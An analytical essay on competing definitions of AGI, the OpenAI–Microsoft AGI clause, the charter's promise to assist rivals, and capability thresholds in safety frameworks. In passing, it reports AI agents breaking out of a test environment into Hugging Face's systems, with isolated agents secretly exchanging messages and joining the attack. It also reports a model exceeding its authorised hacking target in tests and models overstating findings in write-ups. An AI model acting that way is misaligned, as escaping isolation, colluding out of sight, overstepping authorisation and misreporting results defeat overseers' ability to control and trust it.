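The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because it excludes people who gave up, it is somewhat harder to beat than a typical participant's performance. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

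People were still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid participants about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. To match that price, Astra would have had to play nearly 1,500 games for the same money, far more than the benchmark contains.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it declined to call Astra AGI. It reasonably argues that the games Astra learned have fixed rules and clear goals, so doing well at them is weak evidence that a system can handle situations where people disagree about the goal or change it halfway through. But Astra learned the games faster than people did, which is evidence against the claim that AI can only repeat patterns from its training.

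### Mathematics and open-ended research

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence of superhuman skill. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. OpenAI also used the model to produce new results on prime numbers, which it published. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a result about unusually large gaps between primes that nobody had improved in over 80 years.

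Much bigger results followed in the next few months. OpenAI's October release covered hundreds of open problems, and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's models in November. Later that month, as Aaronson reported, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. No human mathematician has produced important results this quickly in so many fields.

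These results do not make the models general, just as superhuman arithmetic does not make a calculator general. Mathematics is a far broader group of tasks than arithmetic or chess, but it is still one among many. The results do refute the claim that current AI cannot produce anything new.

AI did much worse in a test of open-ended research that Epoch AI reported in October 2026. Epoch let models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups also overstated their findings. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

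A large part of the difference is probably that a computer can often check a proof, whereas a researcher looking for a better training method has to choose what to try, pay for each experiment and judge whether a small improvement is real. The test shows that a system can be extraordinary at proving theorems and mediocre at a related kind of intellectual work, but it covered only one discovery, so it cannot show how good AI is at research in general.

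### The six definitions in turn

The verdicts below apply to the best public models of early December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of the detailed evidence is about the original Astra, but its successors do not seem different enough to change any verdict.

| Definition | Verdict | What would change or settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Not met on the likeliest reading | Lasting new skills, acquired after release without engineers |
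| Google Cloud | Not met | A long search that finds no intellectual task people can learn and the system cannot |
| Wikipedia | Undecidable as worded | A list of tasks, and a choice between "most" and "all" |
| Altman, 2023 | Undecidable as worded | A choice between "on average" and "at nearly everything" |
| OpenAI's charter | Not met | Better unaided work than people's across more than half of the economy |
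| Marcus | Not shown, and probably not met | Repeated trials of whole jobs, with human error rates for comparison |

**AWS.** Current models meet several of the requirements on the AWS page. Astra's results in unfamiliar games are good evidence that it can solve problems nobody trained it for, and it can connect fields well enough to format a contract and build a 3D game. It has also improved at something like self-understanding, since OpenAI found it about a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. The main obstacle is the requirement that a system "self-teach". Astra can consult notes from earlier work, but the notes do not change the model, and having notes on a skill is different from having learned it. Someone who accepts notes as learning could consider this requirement met. Even then, no test could establish whether Astra is "human-like" in the strict sense.

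**Google Cloud.** Current models do not meet this definition. Its wording, "any intellectual task", is the easiest to rule out because one clear failure is enough. In April 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* listed several failures, including managing projects that last more than a couple of days, navigating websites, running a vending machine while customers try to scam it, and learning from experience over longer than about a week. Astra has since made the website example look dated. The learning example still holds, because people can spend a year getting better at a job and current models do not improve in that way. This verdict assumes that "understand or learn" requires being able to do a task, not just describe it.

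**Wikipedia.** A reasonable person could use Wikipedia's wording to argue either side. If the definition requires all cognitive tasks, the same failures rule out current models. If it requires only most, the result depends on which tasks are listed. Hendrycks and colleagues list ten abilities, and GPT-5 got full marks on only two, so it fell short of their highly proficient adult on most of them. The newest models could well pass on six or more if graded against *typical* adults. They would almost certainly pass already on a list of short written tasks, such as explaining a tax form or summarising a report.

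**Altman's 2023 definition.** Current models probably meet this definition if it means smarter than typical humans on average. They know far more than any person, write in dozens of languages and are extremely good at mathematics, and these strengths can outweigh their poor ability to learn on the job. The reading that best fits the rest of Altman's post requires models to be smarter at nearly everything, and current models are not. Brockman's "I think we're there" is defensible if the definition refers to an average, but he did not say he meant that.

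The claim that current AI models are AGI is weakest under the definition in OpenAI's charter. That definition covers physical work such as nursing and building, which language models cannot do. On Dingel and Neiman's estimates, a system without a body could reach "most" work only if it was better than people at nearly all desk work, and only if OpenAI counted wages instead of whole jobs. The evidence does not show that any model is that good at desk work. Todd also concluded that AI had not met the charter definition, but used a stricter test, whether employers would prefer AI to a person for almost any job. The charter requires AI to outperform people only at most work, which current AI doesn't do either.

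**Marcus.** AI has gained most in flexibility since Marcus wrote his definition, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence of that flexibility. Reliability is harder to judge. OpenAI reports that on a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on one attempt and 99.2% within four. If the failures had been independent, four attempts would have solved 99.98%, so the model seems to fail repeatedly on some tasks. Without a way to check the answers, a user gets the 88.0% rate rather than something close to 99.2%.

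Astra has also become better at recognising when it should stop. In OpenAI's test with difficult or impossible hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, whereas Astra never did. This restraint is close to the wisdom Marcus asked for, but OpenAI chose and ran the test itself, after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. Nobody has compared Astra's serious errors with those of people across a wide range of whole jobs, and most of Marcus's tests remain unmet or disputed.

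### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. He told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language". He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig based their case on the models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

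To predict the next word well in every kind of text, a model needs grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas therefore suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. One objection is that language and reasoning are separable in people, since brain damage can leave someone unable to use words but still able to play chess or compose music. He replies that language models do not separate the two so cleanly, and that they can use other programs where they are weak.

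He is right that generality and skill are different, and the early chatbots were not narrow as Deep Blue was. The claim that language leads to all other abilities is less convincing. GPT-4 was excellent at language but scored zero on four of the ten abilities in "A Definition of AGI". Two of these were seeing and hearing, which may be unfair tests of a text model, but the others were reasoning and storing memories. All six definitions require some level of skill as well as breadth, and his argument doesn't show that the models have reached that level.

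Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, made the stronger claim in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already had human-level general intelligence. They pointed out that people do not have to be perfect, know every field or make great discoveries to count as intelligent, and thought it inconsistent to require these things of a machine. They also argued that a general intelligence need not resemble a human one.

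This is a good reply to a definition like Hassabis's, which nearly all people would fail. It also addresses the complaint about memory. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. But the comparison doesn't help with definitions that concern work, because someone who forgot each day's training could not do most jobs. So Chen and colleagues could be right about intelligence even if the models don't meet OpenAI's charter definition.

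In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester also announced that AGI was here. Forrester deserves some credit for applying a definition it had published 13 months earlier, but the definition is weak. It describes AI that is effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is closer to narrow AI than to what most people mean by AGI.

Todd thinks it matters how capable AI must be before people call it AGI. AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, as earlier technologies did. AI that can do almost everything people can do is more like an addition to the workforce, and could speed up science and economic growth enormously. If people call today's models AGI, they may conclude that AGI is not very important and fail to prepare for more capable systems. This is a sensible reason to prefer a demanding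 definition, but it concerns the effects of using the word, so it cannot show that people who use it differently are wrong.

Todd also considers the objection that the models are already intelligent enough and only need better software around them. He answers that if nobody has built that software, AGI does not exist yet. By the same reasoning, software that people have already built should count, which is a reason to use Astra's adapted score on ARC-AGI-3.

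Two pioneers of AGI research who spoke to Musser after Astra's release were unpersuaded. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, says that current models have to read the entire internet and use vast computing power for even simple questions. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. The ARC-AGI-3 results support him on cost but not on learning within a game, where Astra needed fewer actions than people did. Google Cloud's, Wikipedia's and OpenAI's definitions do not require this kind of efficiency, so an inefficient machine would meet them if its results were good enough.

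Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, has used Astra and finds that it lets him get more done. He says it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it still lacks a creative spark. The autumn's mathematical results make the claim about creativity harder to sustain, at least in mathematics. His other point is an odd reason to deny that a machine is at human level, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be AGI by most people's standards, even if it could do nothing more.

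## What the definitions have bound developers to do

A definition of AGI may only describe how people use the term. It has more effect when a company publicly promises to act in some way once AGI is near, and the most effect in an enforceable contract, because another party can sue if the company breaks it.

The AWS and Google Cloud pages describe AGI but don't commit either company to build it, test for it or share it. If Amazon sold a product as AGI and it plainly wasn't, consumer-protection law might apply, but that duty would come from the sales claim, not the definition. Wikipedia's editors can't bind anyone either, although two companies could give the article's wording legal force by copying it into a contract. Marcus's definition led to his bet with Brundage, which commits both of them to charitable gifts but places no duty on any developer.

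OpenAI promised in its charter to help certain rivals if they came close to building AGI. It also agreed with Microsoft that the two companies' rights would change once OpenAI reached AGI.

### The AGI clause from 2019 to 2026

The terms in the Microsoft agreements became known as the AGI clause. The companies have not published the full agreements, so outsiders know about them from announcements and press reports. When the clause ended, the programmer Simon Willison collected many of these in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), where he called the clause "weird".

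| Date | Test for AGI | Who decided | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | The charter definition | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft's licence would not cover the AGI technology |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI, reportedly with Microsoft's approval | Microsoft would lose rights to new technology |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and access to research methods would end |
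| February 2026 | Unchanged and still unpublished | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | None needed for payments | Nobody | Nothing that the companies have announced |

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit to create AGI, but the work needed far more money than donors were likely to give. In 2019 OpenAI therefore formed a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which also supplied computing power, as The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts. In return, OpenAI offered to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", which meant Microsoft could sell what OpenAI built on the way to AGI but not AGI itself.

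OpenAI later explained that its nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI, using the charter definition. On paper this strongly favoured OpenAI, because its board could vote to limit the rights of Microsoft, its largest backer, on the basis of a very vague definition. Microsoft presumably accepted this because AGI seemed a long way off and the technology developed before it might be very valuable.

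The 2023 agreement reportedly contained a much more concrete test. According to documents that OpenAI gave to investors, it would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Wired reported in 2025 that Microsoft had to approve any finding that OpenAI had passed this test. The test greatly benefited Microsoft, which couldn't lose its rights until OpenAI's technology could generate that much profit. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year at the time, so a much better model alone would not have freed it from the agreement.

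### Why a profit test says little about intelligence

Two companies that expect to argue about billions of dollars have good reason to prefer a definition based on profits. Accountants can audit profits, and courts have long experience of settling disputes about them. Nobody has comparable experience of deciding whether a machine outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

The reported test was less exact than it sounds, though, because it concerned the *ability* to generate $100 billion in profits. An auditor can confirm profits a company has already earned, but judging whether a system could earn that much requires forecasts of prices, costs and competition, and OpenAI and Microsoft might well have disagreed about them.

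The larger problem is that profits depend on much besides intelligence. A company that made $10 billion a year in profit from a useful but limited chatbot would reach $100 billion in ten years, even if the chatbot never improved. But if three companies each built a machine that could do every job better than people, they might compete until their prices barely covered their costs, and none of the machines would count as AGI. If one company then bought the others and raised prices, its machine could meet the definition without any change to the software.

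The test makes more sense as a rule for ending a business deal. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and the money above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. Microsoft could reasonably want the prospect of a full return before it gave up its rights. The two companies could have written that rule without mentioning AGI and avoided giving the impression that they thought intelligence could be measured in dollars.

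### The expert panel and the end of the clause

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the clause on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until the panel verified AGI. It could also use OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

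Microsoft gained the most from the new AGI terms. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, which the 2019 arrangement had excluded. Its loss of the research methods was limited, because these did not include the models' architecture or weights. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would face limits on computing power, but these limits were far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

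OpenAI gained more freedom to work with other companies, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In exchange, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Fortune valued Microsoft's 27% stake in the new corporation at about $135 billion and reported that the deal lifted a long-standing restriction on OpenAI's fundraising.

OpenAI had once reserved AGI for its nonprofit to govern, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original restructuring plan, calls the end of this arrangement "a poignant loss". The nonprofit kept substantial powers, including appointing the corporation's directors and halting releases on safety grounds, but it no longer has the right to decide what to do with AGI.

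An outside panel is better than a company judging its own work, if the panel is independent. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI. The panel also had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. It could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early but, as far as outsiders could tell, could not force a declaration if OpenAI preferred to wait.

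Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon. They said that their contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", as does the process for determining whether OpenAI has achieved it. The companies still had not published the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether it included the $100 billion test.

Two months later, the companies removed most of the clause's effects. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", but with a new cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

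Microsoft lost its exclusive position but no longer had to worry that a declaration of AGI would end OpenAI's payments to it. OpenAI lost the chance to end those payments early, but it gained a cap on how much it would pay and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI probably benefited more if it badly needed other cloud companies, and Microsoft probably did if AGI was close. It is hard to say more without knowing the amount of the cap.

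The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concluded from its wording about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and he is almost certainly right about payments and exclusivity. It is less clear what happened to Microsoft's access to research methods, which the 2025 terms had also tied to AGI and the announcement does not cover. Brockman said in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, which suggests that this condition ended as well.

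### Amazon's investment in OpenAI

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion to follow "when certain conditions are met". Around that time, The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* identified an initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) and AGI as possible conditions.

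The part about a public offering was correct. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* examines Amazon's securities filings, which describe two events that could force Amazon to buy the remaining shares. One was an OpenAI public offering, and the other was a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon would have five business days to pay. The public version of the filing blacks out the description of that second event. The obligation would end if neither event had happened by the end of 2028.

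The hidden event might have been AGI, a revenue target or something else. GeekWire took a remark by Altman as a sign that it was not AGI: "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But the remark doesn't rule out AGI, because a deal in which Amazon pays more money when OpenAI reaches AGI does not stop at AGI.

Amazon has since paid the full $50 billion, which it disclosed in a filing on 31 July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after the end of June, and did not disclose which milestones, if any, had triggered the payments. OpenAI was not yet a public company. It had filed confidentially for an offering on 8 June, according to Sacra, but Altman later ruled out a listing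 in 2026.

Amazon had the right to buy the remaining shares whenever it wanted and may have chosen to pay early, so the payment doesn't show that OpenAI had secretly met an AGI milestone. The filings show that part of the investment could depend on a public offering, but not that any of it depended on AGI. Nothing in them suggests that the definition on AWS's product page played any role.

### The charter's promise to stop competing

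In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It said it would work out the details case by case, but suggested that the usual trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success" within two years.

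The idea is sensible because two companies that are close to AGI may both skip safety tests, each fearing that the other will finish first. If one of them has credibly promised to drop out and help, the other can slow down. The promise also fits OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it.

The promise only works if rivals believe it, and OpenAI left itself a lot of discretion. It didn't explain who would judge whether a project was value-aligned, who would estimate the odds or what assistance would involve. Helping could mean lending a few safety researchers or handing over all its computing power. The two-year trigger is also only an example, since OpenAI wrote that the typical condition "might be" this one.

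Some critics argued in 2026 that the trigger had been met. The argument is strongest when it uses the companies' own forecasts. In August, Altman predicted that OpenAI would reach AGI internally before 2027, by his own standard. Anthropic's models were at or near the top of general rankings for much of 2026, so if OpenAI was months away from AGI, Anthropic could hardly have been much more than two years away. In October, Hassabis said he expected AGI in two to three years. Anyone who believed these forecasts would have found it hard to deny that some rival had a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI by late 2028.

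The argument is weakest in its use of the word AGI. The charter's promise concerns AGI as the charter defines it, which on a plain reading includes physical work. Hassabis and Altman were forecasting different things. Even if a system that Altman would call AGI is more likely than not, one that outperforms people at most of the work in the economy may not be.

The promise also covers only projects that get close before OpenAI does. OpenAI could argue that it expected to be first and so owed nobody any help. That would be a fair reading of the words but defeat much of their purpose, because in a close race every company may expect to win.

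Whether any rival was safety-conscious enough is also open to dispute. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators permanent employee-level access. The same week, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports both events. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, so the company may be unusually honest about the risk while still taking it.

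The critics are therefore probably right that the companies' own forecasts met the example trigger, if one accepts the companies' looser uses of "AGI". The other conditions are too vague to apply, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. But OpenAI did owe the public an explanation of why the promise had not yet taken effect. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked for one in September, urging OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it was still committed and to describe how it would carry the promise out.

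Altman has shown interest in a different kind of cooperation. When Fortune asked why he didn't meet Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to agree on a safety plan, he replied, "I think that will happen." A joint slowdown would not require OpenAI to give up its attempt to build AGI, but it could conflict with antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. The charter's promise might have the same legal problem, since antitrust regulators normally try to prevent companies from agreeing to stop competing with rivals. Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination will need government support.

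### "Our principles" and the status of the charter

On 26 April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft terms, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but doesn't define AGI. He comes closest to the old promise when he says he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further.

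| | Charter, 2018 | "Our principles", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | None |
| Duty toward rivals | Stop competing and assist, under certain conditions | Expect to collaborate at times |
| Example of a trigger | Better-than-even odds within two years | None |
| Main concern about power | Uses of AI that unduly concentrate it | A few companies that control superintelligence |
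| Changes to the document | Not covered | Promise to explain when, how and why principles change |

A promise to help a particular rival commits a company to much more than an expectation of occasional collaboration does. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, treated the new document as the end of the commitment to step aside. That was a natural conclusion, and OpenAI strengthened it in June by writing in its public policy agenda that five core principles guide its work (OpenAI, 2026).

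But OpenAI has not withdrawn the charter. It was still on the company's website in September, with the promise to assist intact, according to Not For Private Gain. Altman does not mention the charter in "Our principles", so readers can't tell whether those principles replace it or add to it. This fits poorly with the pledge, in the same document, to be transparent about changes in OpenAI's operating principles.

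OpenAI is also not entirely free to drop the charter. Before it restructured in 2025, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the new corporation to publish the charter, which it describes as the principles the corporation will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the use of those principles among the commitments the department secured. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in that department calling the charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

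The promise to assist therefore has some legal support, but probably not enough to make OpenAI keep it. A San Francisco court can hear disputes about the California agreement, and it could easily tell whether OpenAI had taken the charter off its website. Ordering OpenAI to help Anthropic would be much harder, because the charter leaves the trigger and terms for that help to later agreements. According to Not For Private Gain, the promise would have to be in the corporation's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and the certificate does not include it.

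OpenAI's certificate of incorporation includes its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, which gives the word "AGI" a legal role that has outlasted the Microsoft clause. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a 2026 court case that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed.

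Nobody had to decide whether those models were AGI, because the directors' duty applies to safety issues throughout OpenAI's work, not just after some threshold. The vagueness of "AGI" therefore does much less harm here than it did in the Microsoft agreement. *OpenAI Report Card (2026)*, in which critics grade OpenAI's first year under the agreement, reports that the California Attorney General's office is investigating a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That investigation doesn't require deciding whether the agents are AGI either.

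### Duties tied to specific capabilities

In their safety frameworks, AI companies have mostly avoided the word "AGI" and instead named particular dangerous abilities that should make them add safeguards or stop. The examples below come from the 2025 versions of these frameworks, which the companies can revise.

| Company and framework | Example of a threshold | What the company committed to do |
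|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Fully automating any Google team that works on improving AI, at a comparable cost | Strengthen security and make a documented case for safety before release |
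| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Strengthen security and explain how it controls the risk of misaligned goals |

The thresholds for automated research are similar to narrow definitions of AGI, with most of the details specified. Anthropic's threshold uses an entry-level researcher as its reference human and limits the tasks to that person's job. This resembles Altman's median co-worker, except that everyone at Anthropic knows roughly what such a researcher does. The company can give the model that work and look at the results. The threshold excludes unrelated work such as bricklaying, though people may still disagree about whether the model has "fully" automated the job.

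OpenAI's framework led it to pause some of its training and testing in the summer of 2026, as its model Astra approached the critical level for hacking. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra six days later. The pause is good evidence that specific thresholds can change what developers do, while no definition of AGI is known to have made a company stop anything.

The pause also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's framework, which set a precise threshold for critical models but no safeguards for them. OpenAI had planned to update the 2025 version before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI classed Astra as critical without having made the update, and so had to improvise measures such as isolated test environments and extra monitoring.

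These frameworks are mainly public promises that companies can weaken, as Anthropic did when it loosened its commitment to pause in a 2026 revision. Laws can make some commitments enforceable, but that may encourage companies to commit to less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it doesn't follow this document. Its Preparedness Framework is harder to enforce but appears stricter. According to Not For Private Gain, the Frontier Governance Framework omits the commitment to stop development at critical levels and mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company.

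### "Powerful AI" and what narrow thresholds miss

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI and predicted that it could arrive "as early as 2026", as *OpenAI has an AGI problem* notes. In a 2024 essay, he objected that "AGI" was imprecise and had picked up too much science fiction and hype. He described powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer as a remote worker does, working on its own for days or weeks. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

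Amodei's description of powerful AI is better than Altman's "generally smarter than humans" because it specifies which humans to compare the system with and whether it needs a body. It also includes speed and the number of copies, which strongly affect how much a system changes the world. But "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" has some of the same problems as Altman's phrase, since laureates are not all smart in the same way. Amodei was also describing what he expected rather than making a commitment, so his description does not oblige Anthropic to do anything when powerful AI arrives.

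OpenAI also has an alternative goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, planned to "define what that means" when the time came. This goal is narrower than AGI, but OpenAI could still define it to match whatever it has built by then.

The main argument for narrow thresholds is that a developer can test for them and prepare a suitable response. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer can restrict answers about pathogens and protect the weights from theft. A finding that the model is "AGI" would suggest no particular precaution. A specialised model may also be very dangerous without being general, and a rule that applied only to AGI would not cover it.

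The main argument against relying on narrow thresholds is that some effects of AI come from the breadth of a system's abilities. A system that did most office work better than people at a tenth of the cost, but was no help with weapons, hacking or AI research, would stay below every threshold in the table while millions of people lost their jobs. OpenAI's charter definition is vague, but it is at least about that kind of change. Narrow thresholds can also miss combinations of abilities. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time might not have revealed what so many could do together.

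Narrow thresholds are better for decisions a developer has to make quickly, such as whether to release a model next week. Broader measures are more useful for longer-term questions, such as how to tax and share the income if machines take over most paid work. Governments could track that shift directly through employment and wages, without waiting for a company to declare AGI.

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed something between the two. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts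 text, as a shared measure. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, on average, has a perplexity of about 8, and a lower score is better.

Perplexity, like the $100 billion in profits, is a number that an outsider could check, provided that all the companies used the same text and counted words in the same way. It is much more closely related to intelligence than profit is, because a model has to know a great deal to predict text well. But nobody can tell from the score whether a model can run or break into a hospital. It is also unclear how to use the score to measure how much smarter a model is than people, since people are not trained to assign probabilities to the next word and may do it badly for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

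OpenAI seems to recognise part of this problem, because it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But it did not propose a figure for it, name anyone to check that companies obeyed it or set a penalty for ignoring it. Until companies or governments settle those points, the proposal is a public promise that depends on other companies making the same one.
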